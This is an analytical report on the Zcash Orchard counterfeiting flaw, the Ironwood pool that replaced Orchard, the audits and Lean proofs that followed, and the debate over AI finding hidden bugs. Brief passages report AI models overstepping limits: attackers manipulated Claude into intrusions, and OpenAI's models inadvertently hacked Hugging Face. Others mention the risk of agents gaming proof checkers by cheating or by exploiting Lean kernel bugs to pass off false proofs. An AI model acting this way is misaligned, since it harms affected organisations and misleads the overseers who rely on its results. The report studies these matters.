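The nodes reject the last withdrawal because it would push the pool's balance below zero. No more than 100 coins can leave, so the supply outside the pool is safe. The forger could have made a million false coins inside the pool as easily as 30, and the limit would still have been 100.

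The 30 coins stuck at the end are real, and the forger's counterfeit coins are outside, where anyone will accept them. If the other owners had withdrawn first, the counterfeit coins would have been stuck instead.

In June, Orchard was at best in the situation shown in the table's third row. A balance of 70 looks the same whether a forger or an honest owner withdrew the missing 30. According to GitHub's advisory, the turnstile "confirmed the total supply remained intact", but this is true only of the coins outside Orchard. The pool's balance was about 4.5 million ZEC in late May, which ruled out only a forger who had already emptied it. If someone had withdrawn a million false coins over the previous four years, the balance would still have been 4.5 million, but honest owners would have believed they held 5.5 million.

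Investigators could also look for odd patterns in how many coins each Orchard transaction spends and creates. According to GitHub, this is possible but inconclusive, because ordinary private payments vary so much.

Some users suspected that any real check would need a backdoor. In *David Schwartz Ripple Calms ZEC Holders*, John quotes a user on X who asked how Zcash could prove that nobody had exploited the flaw without implying that a backdoor existed, and adds that nobody gave a clear answer. The turnstile doesn't need a backdoor, because it uses only the amounts entering and leaving the pool, which have always been public. However, it can't identify a forged coin from those amounts.

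### How likely is it that someone forged coins?

Wilcox and colleagues thought earlier misuse was unlikely, mainly because few people could have managed it. They argued that experts had missed the flaw for years, that Hornby had probably found it before any attackers did, and that the network then fixed it quickly.

The argument from rare skill is somewhat persuasive, since few people understand these circuits well and many of those who do have worked on Zcash. But experts had examined Orchard's circuit less than Wilcox and colleagues implied, and only one dishonest person would have needed to find the flaw. Exploiting it was also much easier than finding it, since Hornby had a working exploit within hours of the first alert.

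His head start over other users of Opus 4.8 is weak evidence that no one else found the flaw first. The model had been available for less than five days when the network disabled Orchard payments, or about 0.3% of the time the flaw was open. No one has shown that finding the flaw required the model, so someone may have found it in the four years before the model's release. One forum member also thought the outcome was lucky, since a North Korean hacker could have used the same model.

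The quick response is the best supported of the three reasons, though it covers only about three days. For most of that time, only Hornby and a small group of engineers are known to have heard of the flaw, and the first patch did not reveal where the error was. A leak followed by an attack in that time seems very unlikely.

The Orchard pool's balance is further evidence against forgery, at least on a huge scale. ZEC rose from about $45 in September 2025 to around $700 by the end of the year, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). A forger seeking profit would have had a strong reason to empty the pool then, but it still held about 4.5 million ZEC in May 2026.

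Slow withdrawals of counterfeit coins are harder to rule out. Blockstream points out that an attacker could have spread them over many days without standing out from normal traffic. It also cites the data firm Bitquery, which noted that any counterfeits never withdrawn would still be in Orchard. The forger would have gained nothing from those coins unless someone inside the pool accepted them as payment.

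Wilcox and colleagues are therefore probably right that nobody forged coins on a large scale. Their reasons do less to rule out a forger who took a modest amount and kept quiet.

The turnstile can't help with theft, the other way to exploit the flaw, because a stolen coin is real and leaves the pool's balance correct. Ironwood may reveal some old thefts, since owners who try to move a stolen coin will find that the nodes treat it as already spent. But they won't easily know whether the flaw was the cause.

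### How Ironwood works

Ironwood is a new pool built on Orchard's corrected circuit, with a machine-checked proof that its design does not allow this kind of forgery. In their design document, the Zcash Protocol Developers describe it as Orchard's successor. Most of Orchard's keys, addresses and proof machinery stay the same, which meant less new code to write and check. The upgrade changed the following things:

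1. **A separate pool.** Nodes keep a list of commitments, a list of nullifiers and a public balance for Ironwood, all separate from Orchard's.
2. **No deposits into Orchard.** Nodes reject any transaction that would add ZEC to the old pool.
3. **No payments to other people inside Orchard.** The circuit has a new switch that blocks them. Owners can still split a coin into smaller ones that they keep.
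4. **Automatic routing.** A payment to an existing Orchard address now arrives in Ironwood, so users don't need new addresses.
5. **Withdrawals through the turnstile.** To pay someone with an Orchard coin, its owner has to take it out of the pool, and the nodes subtract the amount from Orchard's public balance.

The ban on payments inside Orchard makes the biggest difference to the supply. Before Ironwood, a forger could have paid other Orchard users with false coins without going through the turnstile, and those users could have passed the coins on in the same way. People might then have been able to spend more coins than should exist. After the upgrade, the only useful thing a holder can do with a false coin is try to withdraw it.

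Sean Bowe, who presented the new rules, said people would be able to transact with "no more than the amount that is supposed to exist", according to The Block's *Zcash finalizes Ironwood upgrade plan, targets July activation* (2026).

Wilcox stressed that this protection would begin with the first block under the new rules, before anyone had moved a coin. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* reports that he thought people were confusing the claim that nobody had created counterfeit coins with the claim that the current supply was sound. "I'm prioritizing the second one," he wrote. He said that even if someone had forged an unlimited amount in Orchard, anyone running a node could verify from the first day that no more than about 16 million ZEC was circulating.

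He was right about the total, but he also wrote that Ironwood would "snuff out any excess ZEC", which is easy to misread. The rules limit how many coins leave Orchard, not which ones. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* goes further and tells users that genuine coins will cross into Ironwood while any counterfeits stay stranded. Galaxy Research likewise describes any counterfeits as "permanently quarantined". But in the example above, the counterfeits got out and genuine coins were stranded.

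The upgrade also prepared for quantum computers, which might one day break the mathematics behind Zcash's commitments. An attacker could then claim that an old commitment contained a different note. The random value that hides an Ironwood note depends on the note's owner, amount and other contents, so a future recovery system could check that the note is the original one. This does not make current payments safe from quantum computers, and Zcash's developers have not yet designed the recovery system.

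### From proposal to activation

Shielded Labs first mentioned a replacement pool in the 4 June disclosure. Two days later, it formally proposed Ironwood together with ZODL, Project Tachyon, the Zcash Foundation and another development team, Valar Group. MEXC's *Zcash Proposes Ironwood, A New Shielded Pool to Restore Supply Verification* (2026) reports that they were aiming for late July, after support for the old zcashd node software ended at block 3,417,100.

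Bowe published the planned rules on 8 June. Wilcox still considered the upgrade date uncertain, but ZODL kept its target of late July. The upgrade took effect at block 3,428,143 on 28 July, 55 days after the hard fork that restored Orchard payments.

"Orchard was fixed in 5 days and replaced in 60," Josh Swihart of ZODL wrote on X, counting from Hornby's discovery. ZODL was one of several organisations that had backed the proposal. By Swihart's count, a team of 14 at ZODL made 82% of the code changes accepted for the repair and the move to Ironwood.

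### Could a counterfeiter leave first?

One of the first people to reply to the disclosure objected that a fast counterfeiter could move false coins into the new pool before honest owners moved their real ones. This is correct, and Ironwood's rules do not prevent it.

The June proposal offered a partial answer. As MEXC explains it, a counterfeiter would have to either move the false coins and risk revealing that they existed, or leave them in Orchard and perhaps never get them out. But the risk of moving them early is small, because nodes accept every withdrawal that has a valid proof while plenty of ZEC remains in the pool. A withdrawal of false coins also looks like any other, since only the amount is public and a counterfeiter can keep that small.

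A counterfeiter also had more than seven weeks' warning between the proposal and the upgrade, and anyone could withdraw from Orchard during that time. Blocking all withdrawals would have stopped a counterfeiter, but it would also have trapped honest owners' coins.

The objection is still not a good argument against Ironwood. Without the upgrade, a counterfeiter could have withdrawn the same coins and also paid people inside Orchard with other counterfeit ones. Ironwood prevented such payments but could not undo earlier withdrawals.

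If counterfeit coins have left the pool, who bears the loss depends on the order in which people withdraw, not on whose coins are real. Someone who unknowingly accepted a counterfeit coin can keep its full value by withdrawing early, while someone who deposited real ZEC in 2022 may find the pool empty. A forum member asked whether developers should identify and burn the counterfeits, but they can't, because counterfeit coins look the same as real ones. Ironwood's rules provide no compensation for the people who bear the loss.

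ZODL plays this down in *Ironwood*, its guide for wallet users, which says their funds are safe whether or not they move them. John reports a more careful view from David Schwartz, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Ripple, that people who stay in Orchard will lose nothing if nobody exploited the flaw. The owners can't know whether anyone did. According to GitHub's advisory, a future turnstile violation could also leave people unable to withdraw.

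The owners are like bank customers who hear a rumour that money is missing. Leaving early costs little in fees and removes the risk of being last. If it weren't for privacy, almost everyone would have good reason to leave immediately.

### What moving costs in privacy

When coins move from Orchard to Ironwood, the ledger shows the amount but not the sender or the recipient. The amount alone can help identify the owner. If an exchange knows that a customer withdrew 1,234.567 ZEC, and exactly that amount later moves between the pools, the exchange can guess that the coins belong to that customer.

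ZODL's wallet therefore offers to split a balance into several smaller transfers and send them at different times. It first divides the coins inside Orchard, which is why the new rules still let owners split a coin. Bowe says this "enables a privacy safeguard".

A small balance can take a couple of hours to move this way, and a larger one takes longer. The wallet sends the transfers through a different server from the one it uses to read the ledger. ZODL also strongly recommends Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, because the server could otherwise link that address to the amounts. Users in a hurry can move everything in one transfer, but then the ledger shows the full amount.

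Waiting only delays the disclosure, because paying someone from an old Orchard balance now takes the money out of the pool and makes the amount public.

The other drawback, reduced privacy, does shrink over time. A payment from Ironwood hides among the commitments already in that pool. There were none on 28 July, so early arrivals had far fewer other coins to hide among than in Orchard. Galaxy Research noticed that fear of a shortfall encourages people to leave Orchard early, while privacy encourages them to wait.

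Some users may not have thought about this choice. According to Cake Wallet's *ironwood migration*, the wallet automatically starts moving an Orchard balance the first time the user opens it after the upgrade, once it has caught up with the ledger.

### How much has left Orchard

Orchard had already shrunk considerably before Ironwood opened. These are the approximate balances from late May to the end of July:

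| Date in 2026 | ZEC in Orchard | ZEC in Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 4.5 million | not yet open |
| 11 June | 3.88 million | not yet open |
| 28 July, at activation | 3.66 million | 0 |
| 28 July, later that day | 3.6 million | 40,207 |
| 30 July | 3.29 million | 410,000 to 413,000 |

A net total of about 620,000 ZEC, or 14% of the pool, left between late May and 11 June. Only about 220,000 more left in the following seven weeks. A counterfeiter would probably have rushed to withdraw coins in early June, when the flaw became public. Many frightened owners would probably have done the same, so the balances don't show whether counterfeiters were among those who withdrew.

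On 11 June, the blockchain analysis company Arkham pointed out a large transfer out of Orchard. AMBCrypto reported the transfer but did not treat it as proof of counterfeiting, and Arkham acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the balances inside the pool. The size of the transfer is not suspicious in itself, because a rich owner of real coins had good reason to withdraw them that week.

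According to Galaxy Research, roughly 11% of Orchard's balance moved to Ironwood within two days of its opening. That figure is Ironwood's total divided by the 3.66 million ZEC in Orchard at activation. Orchard's balance had fallen by only about 370,000 ZEC, or 10%. The other 40,000 or so ZEC in Ironwood probably came from transparent addresses or other pools, so counting the coins in Ironwood slightly overstates how many have left Orchard.

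Early figures are a poor guide to how the migration will end, because the owners who check their wallets most often tend to move their coins first. Some coins will never move because their owners have lost the keys. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* therefore predicts the migration will never reach 100%, and notes the two oldest pools still contain coins years after newer pools replaced them.

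None of these accounts mentions the turnstile rejecting a withdrawal. That isn't yet good evidence against counterfeiting, because Orchard still holds 3.29 million ZEC and the nodes would have rejected a withdrawal only if it was larger than the whole remaining balance.

### What the migration could prove

The June proposal described two possible outcomes. If nobody tried to withdraw more than the pool should contain, that would be strong evidence that nobody had forged coins. If someone did try, the nodes would reject the withdrawal and the forgery would become public. But nobody can tell which outcome is happening until Orchard is almost empty, and lost coins may keep it from ever getting that low.

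The accounting is simple:

*Orchard's balance = real coins still inside − false coins that have left*

In the earlier example, the balance after the forger's withdrawal was 100 − 30 = 70. The balance of 70 is public, but nobody knows the 100 or the 30.

If Orchard emptied without the turnstile detecting an excess, that would suggest that someone had used the flaw. Some owners have almost certainly lost their keys, so some real coins can never leave. If the balance reached zero anyway, counterfeit coins must have left in their place. Galaxy Research wrote that this outcome would prove that nobody had ever used the flaw, but even if no owner had lost a key, an empty pool would not rule out theft.

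A migration that leaves a small balance in Orchard would be more reassuring. Suppose the balance settles at 100,000 ZEC after everyone who can move their coins has done so, and analysts estimate that owners have lost between 100,000 and 200,000 ZEC. Then between zero and 100,000 counterfeit ZEC have left the pool. Better estimates of lost coins would narrow the range, but they would have to be very precise to show that nobody had forged any.

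Lost coins could also hide a small forgery permanently. If owners had lost the keys to 2% of the ZEC in Orchard at activation, a forger could have taken about 73,000 ZEC, worth some $35 million at the time, and everyone who still had their keys could have withdrawn their full balance.

The clearest proof of forgery would be a failed withdrawal of a valid Orchard coin because the pool's balance was too low. The rejected transaction would not enter the ledger, but the coin's owner could publish it, and anyone with a node could check the proof and the pool's balance. Even that would not identify the forger or show when the counterfeit coins had left the pool.

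ZODL's explanations differ on how much Ironwood can settle. *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* describes the new pool as a way "to settle the question for good", just after explaining that nobody can prove the flaw went unused by looking inside Orchard. In its article on the migration, ZODL tells users that the percentage moved measures adoption and does not verify the supply. The second description is more accurate because the cap on spendable coins has applied since the first block, regardless of how many people move their coins. Even if everyone moves, the question of past forgery may stay open.

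## New audits and a machine-checked proof

Ironwood limits the damage from the old pool, but it runs on almost the same circuit. If that circuit had a second missing constraint, a forger could create coins in Ironwood, as had been possible in Orchard. In the eight weeks after the repair, Anthropic used its Mythos model to search Zcash for more flaws, the security firm zkSecurity audited the circuit, and Project Tachyon led work on a mathematical proof about the new pool. None of them reported another way to forge coins in Zcash.

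### The Mythos search

Anthropic ran the first of these checks at the request of Shielded Labs. By 13 June, Wilcox had announced that Mythos had found no other serious bugs. The result is encouraging because Mythos had done far better in Anthropic's hacking tests than Opus 4.8, the model Hornby used.

The reported result doesn't identify which code was searched, so it is hard to tell how encouraging it is. "Zcash" could mean the Orchard circuit, the proof system beneath it, the node programs or the wallets, and a search of all of them would probably examine each less closely. The strength of the result also depends on the number of runs. On this evidence, outsiders have to trust the company that ran the search and the organisation that asked for it.

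A search that finds nothing makes a flaw less likely, but how much less depends on the quality of the search. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the corrected circuit has another serious flaw. If Mythos would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would find the flaw only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%.

Those detection rates are invented. Anthropic could estimate a real one by repeating the search on the old circuit and counting how often the search finds Hornby's flaw. But a model that reliably finds one kind of error may miss others.

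### One week, two auditors and a scanner

zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) is easier to judge, because the firm lists the versions it examined, what it left out and how long it took. Two consultants began on 8 June and worked for a week on behalf of the Tachyon Foundation. They concentrated on the corrected Orchard circuit, the part that NCC Group's main review had excluded in 2021, and the halo2 gadgets it uses. They also examined the code that checks proofs and the Orchard code that handles keys, addresses and signatures.

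With only a week to review that much code, the consultants started with the areas where they thought a soundness flaw was most likely. They warn that areas where they found nothing may still have flaws. At the client's request, they skipped gadgets that Orchard doesn't use. One group of these computes SHA-256, a common hash function, and has known soundness flaws that zkSecurity calls serious. These flaws don't put Orchard's users at risk, but they could affect another project that uses the library.

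The audit started on the day Bowe published the planned rules for Ironwood. It covered Orchard's code, so it probably did not include the changes developers later made for the new pool.

The consultants found no flaw that affected the security of the deployed Orchard protocol. They reported four lesser problems:

| Problem | Severity | Consequence for Orchard |
|---|---|---|
| A hash gadget leaves part of its result unconstrained if the message is empty | Medium | None, because Orchard never hashes an empty message this way |
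| A gadget that multiplies fixed points does not force two multiplications to use the same secret number | Low | None, because Orchard doesn't need it to |
| Wallet tools do not check that the encrypted copy of a note matches the payment the user approves | Low | A user could lose coins |
| A low-level function accepts proofs with extra data at the end | Informational | Limited, because other code checks the length |

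The first two resemble the original flaw because each leaves a value less constrained than a programmer might assume. They matter to Zcash mainly because someone may change Orchard's code later. For example, a programmer who started using the hash gadget with empty messages could introduce a real soundness flaw without changing the gadget.

zkSecurity's AI scanner, zkao, flagged both of these problems. This is further evidence that AI can spot missing constraints in halo2 code. But the audit report doesn't give the scanner's number of false alarms or say whether the consultants would have found the same problems without it.

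The wallet problem could affect ordinary users who prepare a payment on one device and approve it on another. The recipient finds the payment by decrypting a copy of the note, but Orchard's code had no ready-made way for the approving device to check that copy. If the first device supplied a bad copy, the user could approve the right amount to the right person and still send coins that the recipient could neither see nor spend. Nodes would accept the payment because the network's rules do not require the copy to be readable.

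### A proof about a copy of the circuit

The consultants also spent a substantial part of the audit on a first formal proof of the whole Orchard circuit. Unlike a search for errors, which can always miss one, a proof covers every possible set of values that a dishonest payer might supply. If the proof is valid and concerns the right circuit, the circuit cannot accept a false payment. The remaining doubt is about exactly what the proof covers and what it assumes.

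zkSecurity wrote the circuit's constraints in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It then proved that this version was both sound and complete, so it accepts every honest payment and none that breaks the stated rules.

Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a step they have not proved yet. The finished proof contains no such gaps and assumes only one mathematical fact, the number of points on the elliptic curve that Orchard uses. This assumption is a minor weakness. The developer oxarbitrage, who had also made it in an earlier set of Lean proofs about Orchard, notes that Zcash's team had confirmed the number with mathematical software.

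The proof's main weakness is that no program checked whether its version of Orchard's circuit matches the original. The original is written in the programming language Rust, and zkSecurity translated it into Lean by hand with AI help. The translators had strong instructions to follow the original, but zkSecurity concedes that it could "accidentally have formalized different circuits than Orchard actually uses".

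The audit contains an example of this. The hash gadget is unsound for empty messages, so an attempt to prove it sound for every message should fail. The AI-written translation accepted only messages with at least one piece, which made the proof possible but left a real flaw out of the version being proved. The result for Orchard still holds because Orchard's messages are never empty.

An earlier proof shows that a formal model can leave out an important part of a circuit. Before Hornby found the flaw, oxarbitrage had proved that the circuit's double-and-add method correctly multiplies a point on the curve. The missing constraint was in this calculation, but the theorem could still be true, presumably because the starting point was a given in the formal model.

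zkSecurity's proof should be better at catching this kind of error, because it works with the constraints themselves. If the translators had faithfully copied a circuit with a missing constraint, they should have been unable to prove it sound. The firm believes its process would have exposed any such gap in the full circuit "with very high probability". A good test would be to translate the old, faulty circuit in the same way and see whether the proof failed, but the audit report doesn't mention one.

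A second limit was that people had not written or reviewed every statement about the circuit's smaller parts, although the consultants reviewed and helped write the top-level statement of what the circuit should do. An error in one of those lower-level statements might not affect Orchard today, but it could mislead a programmer who reused the part elsewhere.

### The Ironwood proof

Project Tachyon aimed for a proof covering the entire new pool. On 7 July, Wilcox said the project was "on the verge of producing a mathematical proof" that Zcash's latest pools had no undetectable counterfeiting bugs. According to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026), the announcement helped lift the price that day.

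The project published its proof on 28 July, when Ironwood opened. The main property it proves is that the pool cannot pay out more than entered it. The proof has more than 2,700 theorems in Lean, though many theorems in a large Lean project are small steps towards a few important ones.

The proof is meant to show that nobody can create false coins. This differs from the turnstile rule, which does not distinguish false coins from real ones. If the proof applies to the pool that people actually use, every honest owner's coins have real ZEC behind them.

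The work involved Tal Derei from the Zcash team, Gregor Mitscha-Baude of zkSecurity, and Daira-Emma Hopwood, one of the ZODL engineers who had confirmed the original flaw. Bowe said the result was more than a proof about the circuit. "Soundness of our zk-SNARK would have been great on its own," he wrote, referring to the type of zero-knowledge proof Zcash uses. According to The Block, he credited the collaboration with "eliminating all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs from the new Ironwood protocol".

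Galaxy Research's *zcash ironwood upgrade* describes formal verification against counterfeiting as still rare in working systems. Zcash was not alone in using formal verification, though. Five days earlier, StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) had announced public Lean proofs about the logic of another private pool.

### Does the proof cover the code that nodes run?

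Bowe's claim covers only undetectable bugs. CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* (2026) summarises Project Tachyon's reasoning that these can exist only in the specification, the formal description of how the protocol works. If a bug in the node software lets through a payment that breaks the specification, someone can later find that payment by replaying the ledger with correct software.

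Vadim Zacodil, a former contributor to the blockchain project NEAR Protocol, explained the difference between detectable and undetectable bugs with an example from Bitcoin. In 2010, someone used a bug to create 184 billion false bitcoin. Everyone could see the extra coins, and the network removed them by rolling back the ledger.

The reasoning is sound only if the specification includes the exact constraints that the network enforces. Orchard's flaw was in the Rust code that built the circuit, not in the written design, so a proof based only on that design could have succeeded in 2022 and still missed the flaw. Replaying the ledger could not expose a forgery either.

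The copying problem also matters for Ironwood. To rule out another hidden flaw of the same kind, the developers have to show that the constraints in the Lean proof are the same ones used to generate the nodes' verification key.

zkSecurity was working on that link two weeks before Ironwood opened. Its report of 14 July describes a plan with the Tachyon Foundation to have a computer check that the Lean version matches halo2's constraints, and to review the specification of each part carefully. Together, these steps would remove both limits of the June proof. The Block's report on the launch calls Ironwood formally verified but doesn't mention either step, so it is not evidence that the team had finished them. If the Ironwood proof still relied on a hand-made copy, Bowe's "all sources" was too strong.

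Other projects have shown that a proof about a model can be linked to the code in use. In Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026), the developers first proved a property of a model of their balance checks, and later proved that the C++ function they used was equivalent to the model.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, went further with the encrypted messaging system Signal. Their proofs cover the machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, of Signal's unmodified software. They describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic implementation. If they are right, the Ironwood proof probably did not cover the complete node software. For Project Tachyon's purpose, it only needed to cover the exact circuit.

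### What AI shortened

According to The Block, Project Tachyon said that AI had reduced work that once took years to a matter of weeks. The Ironwood proof did appear within weeks, 50 days after zkSecurity began its audit on 8 June. "Years" is an untested estimate, because no second team did the same work without AI for comparison.

AI is well suited to this work because Lean checks its proofs. A language model may write many wrong proofs before a right one, but Lean should reject the wrong ones, so people don't have to follow every step of the successful proof or trust the model that wrote it.

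People still have to check that the model proved the right thing. Axiom, which used AI agents to write proofs about its own system, treats the translation of the system into Lean and the statement of what it should do as trusted, and both need human review. Axiom also uses a separate tool to check the theorems, partly to stop an agent from getting credit for a proof by cheating.

In the Signal project, agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depended on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules describing the processor. People still have to check those 26,000 lines, which is far easier than checking the whole proof but still a lot of work. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work will probably go into writing and reviewing the specifications.

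### What a correct proof can still miss

oxarbitrage had also proved that if two notes have the same nullifier under the same key, they must have the same commitment, and described this as a proof of double-spend prevention. The theorem was correct but did not rule out double-spending, since it remained true throughout the four years when a forger could have spent one Orchard coin repeatedly.

The theorem doesn't cover a forger who uses a different key each time. Preventing the attack required that a note have only one accepted nullifier, whatever key the payer supplied. A computer can check a proof of either property, but people have to work out which property the currency needs.

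Ironwood's main property concerns the pool's total, so a proof of it would not by itself rule out theft, which the Orchard flaw had also made possible. A pool can pay out exactly what entered it and still pay the wrong person. zkSecurity's proof is more relevant to theft because it concerns everything the circuit is supposed to enforce, including the payer's right to spend the coin.

Proofs of this kind also depend on assumptions about cryptography. For Orchard, oxarbitrage had to assume that nobody could find two inputs to certain hash functions that gave the same output. Researchers have good reasons to believe this, but no proof. The design also relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer might solve. If such an assumption failed, the Lean proof would still be correct, but it would no longer show that the pool was secure.

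Lean itself could also be wrong. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Breitner describes a short spike that year in bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, and in other checkers. AI had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might use such a bug to pass off a false proof, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

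This is probably a smaller risk for Ironwood than an incomplete specification. Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several independent programs, since the same bug is unlikely to affect all of them. Breitner has since created a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People can recheck older proofs the same way, including Ironwood's, without rewriting them.

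The rest of Zcash's software needs separate checks. Several of the flaws that researchers found in spring 2026 were in the node programs, and a proof about the pool would not have prevented them. A bug that can be detected later can still do harm, because people may accept false coins before someone replays the ledger. A *Grant Application* to verify parts of Zebra proposes starting with basic rules such as how nodes calculate the reward for each block and when they switch to an upgrade.

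## The debate over AI and hidden flaws, June to December 2026

The new audits and proofs protect only Zcash, but many commentators were thinking about other software. If one researcher with a publicly available model could find a four-year-old flaw in Zcash, an attacker could presumably find similar flaws in other software. Commentators disagreed about how well defenders could keep up, and about whether AI or the design of private currencies was the real problem.

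### Was Zcash lucky?

Eli Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer who helped create Zcash, thought the currency was lucky that a friendly researcher found the flaw. In a Bloomberg interview that The Star reprinted, he predicted cases in which "the bad guys will find the bugs first". He and three others had written an earlier paper with an error that made it possible to forge coins in Sprout, and experts missed that flaw for years.

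Shielded Labs gives more credit to planning. It had paid Hornby to look for flaws before attackers found them, and it says this worked. The contract was certainly good value, since Hornby was working part-time and found a flaw in a pool worth billions of dollars. But Least Authority's auditors were also paid to review the same code that spring, and they apparently missed the flaw. Paying for reviews improves the odds of finding a flaw but doesn't guarantee it. There is also no way to prove that Hornby found this one before any attacker did.

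Nicole Farrar, co-chief executive of the cryptography company o1Labs, told Bloomberg that such discoveries would change "what's considered as the standard of care". Developers who released important code without an AI review would then look careless. Farrar also thought open-source software might be more exposed, because attackers can read its code.

Anthropic's rules give that second point some support, since they let ordinary users search source code for flaws but not compiled programs. But open code also helps defenders. Hornby did not need anyone's permission to read Orchard's circuit, and outside researchers made most of the other discoveries described below. A currency would also struggle to keep its code secret. In June, mining pools refused to install even an emergency patch until they had read it.

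### Critics of private currencies

The security technologist Bruce Schneier draws a harsher conclusion in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (Schneier, 2026). He objects that nobody can know whether a thief used the flaw, and calls this fragility "the fundamental problem that makes blockchain such a bad idea". Most of the piece repeats a news article, *Claude Opus Found a Four-Year-Old Hole in Zcash's Privacy Layer* (Paganini, 2026), including the remark that Hornby found a flaw "fast enough to be embarrassing".

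Schneier's conclusion is too broad, because his objection applies only to ledgers that hide the money supply. Everyone could see the false bitcoin of 2010. One reader replied that the problem was specific to Zcash, but other currencies also hide amounts.

Blockstream blames complexity, because a large circuit has more places where a missing constraint can go unnoticed. The company therefore prefers systems with less code and a simple check that the amounts balance. Its own Liquid network also hides amounts, and the company concedes that a mistake in Liquid's code could also allow undetectable counterfeiting. It describes the difference as "quantitative", meaning that Liquid has less code and relies on older methods.

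This is plausible, but Blockstream gives no count of flaws in the two kinds of system. It also doesn't make AI less important, because AI doesn't tire and so has its greatest advantage over human readers when code is complex. Attackers benefit from this as much as auditors do.

### Have attackers used AI?

The best-known suspected cases came before Hornby's discovery. In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from the trading platform Drift and $292 million from KelpDAO, another crypto service. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) attributes both thefts to North Korean groups. The firm, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, cites the movement of money before and after the KelpDAO attack as evidence for that attribution.

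The evidence that the thieves used AI is much weaker. TRM Labs writes only that its analysts "have begun to speculate" that AI was used to research targets and deceive staff. A Bloomberg article of 15 May, carried by the Miami Herald as *Hackers armed with AI stoke fears for $130 billion crypto sector*, goes further and reports that the attackers appear to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits. It quotes a TRM investigator, Nick Carlsen, who "highly" suspects this because North Korea had never done such things before.

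Researchers told Bloomberg that they infer the use of AI from an attack's sophistication and from how hard its target was to identify. They also pointed to a sudden rise in thefts. The number of attacks on decentralised finance, which lets people lend and trade cryptocurrency through automated programs, almost doubled between March and April. But the sophistication could also come from well-funded human teams. The Drift attackers prepared for months and sent people to meet the company's employees in person. As far as the published accounts show, neither theft depended on a hidden error in a proof system, so they are weak evidence of whether attackers are finding flaws like Orchard's.

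An AI company has better evidence when the attacker uses its own model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had manipulated Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner. Although this was not a theft, AI was clearly involved.

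Experiments suggest that AI could help thieves a lot. Anthropic found in December 2025 that AI could have carried out more than half of that year's blockchain attacks on its own. In a test by two engineers at the investment firm a16z, an AI that had studied past attacks always found the weakness but could not fully design a profitable exploit. Hornby and Claude had less trouble building an exploit for Orchard.

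Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that by late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The warning is a forecast by companies that know the models well, some of which also sell them. It doesn't help establish who carried out the April thefts or how.

### What defenders have found since June

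The record of AI-assisted discoveries by defenders is much clearer, because the finders publish them and the developers confirm them by fixing the code. Axiom, which makes a proof system called OpenVM, built an AI auditor for its own software, then tried it on Starknet, a network holding about $400 million of users' assets. Sun (2026) reports in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* that the auditor found a soundness flaw and confirmed it by producing a false proof that the normal software accepted. Axiom reported the flaw on 5 June, the day after the Zcash disclosure.

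Users' money was not at risk, because only an authorised operator can submit proofs to Starknet. Starknet's developers had introduced the flaw in June 2026, while reorganising code that zkSecurity had audited eleven months earlier. Sun first wrote that the flaw had survived an audit by zkSecurity, then corrected this in August. The flaw was at most five days old when Axiom reported it, while Orchard's lasted four years. This is a good argument for running an AI review after every change instead of only before a launch.

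The Starknet result is also relevant to how much guidance a model needs. Axiom gave its auditor a general instruction and did not direct it to any particular component, but the auditor still had expert help in the form of a private database of earlier flaws and false alarms.

zkSecurity made similar discoveries with zkao, the scanner it used in its audit of Orchard. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography*, describe results from three projects, one of which was Axiom's own OpenVM.

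| Software | Who ran the AI tool | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| Starknet's proof system | Axiom | One soundness flaw |
| OpenVM, a proof system | zkSecurity | One critical soundness flaw |
| CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library | zkSecurity | Seven bugs, at least one critical |
| bron-crypto, Bron Labs' library for shared signatures | zkSecurity | Four bugs |

Developers have fixed all of these. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* points out that the OpenVM flaw was in a supporting library and affected only programs that used it. Still, Axiom had an AI auditor continuously searching OpenVM for soundness flaws, and a competitor's tool found a critical one. Even a developer who meets Farrar's standard of care may need more than one tool.

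Both companies sell or promote their auditing skills and choose which results to publish. Their posts show that AI can find serious flaws in this kind of code, but not how often it misses them, because nobody knows how many flaws the tools overlooked.

### A test with known answers

Anthropic's experiments on logic bugs give a better idea of the failure rate. In a logic bug, such as Orchard's missing constraint, a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, often without crashing. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using AI to find such bugs and concludes that the simplest worked best.

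The researchers took 21 known bugs from four ordinary programs and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair. In half the trials they also told the model which rule the code should obey. Each method had three attempts at each bug. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports these results:

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
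|---|---|---|
| An AI agent reviews the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
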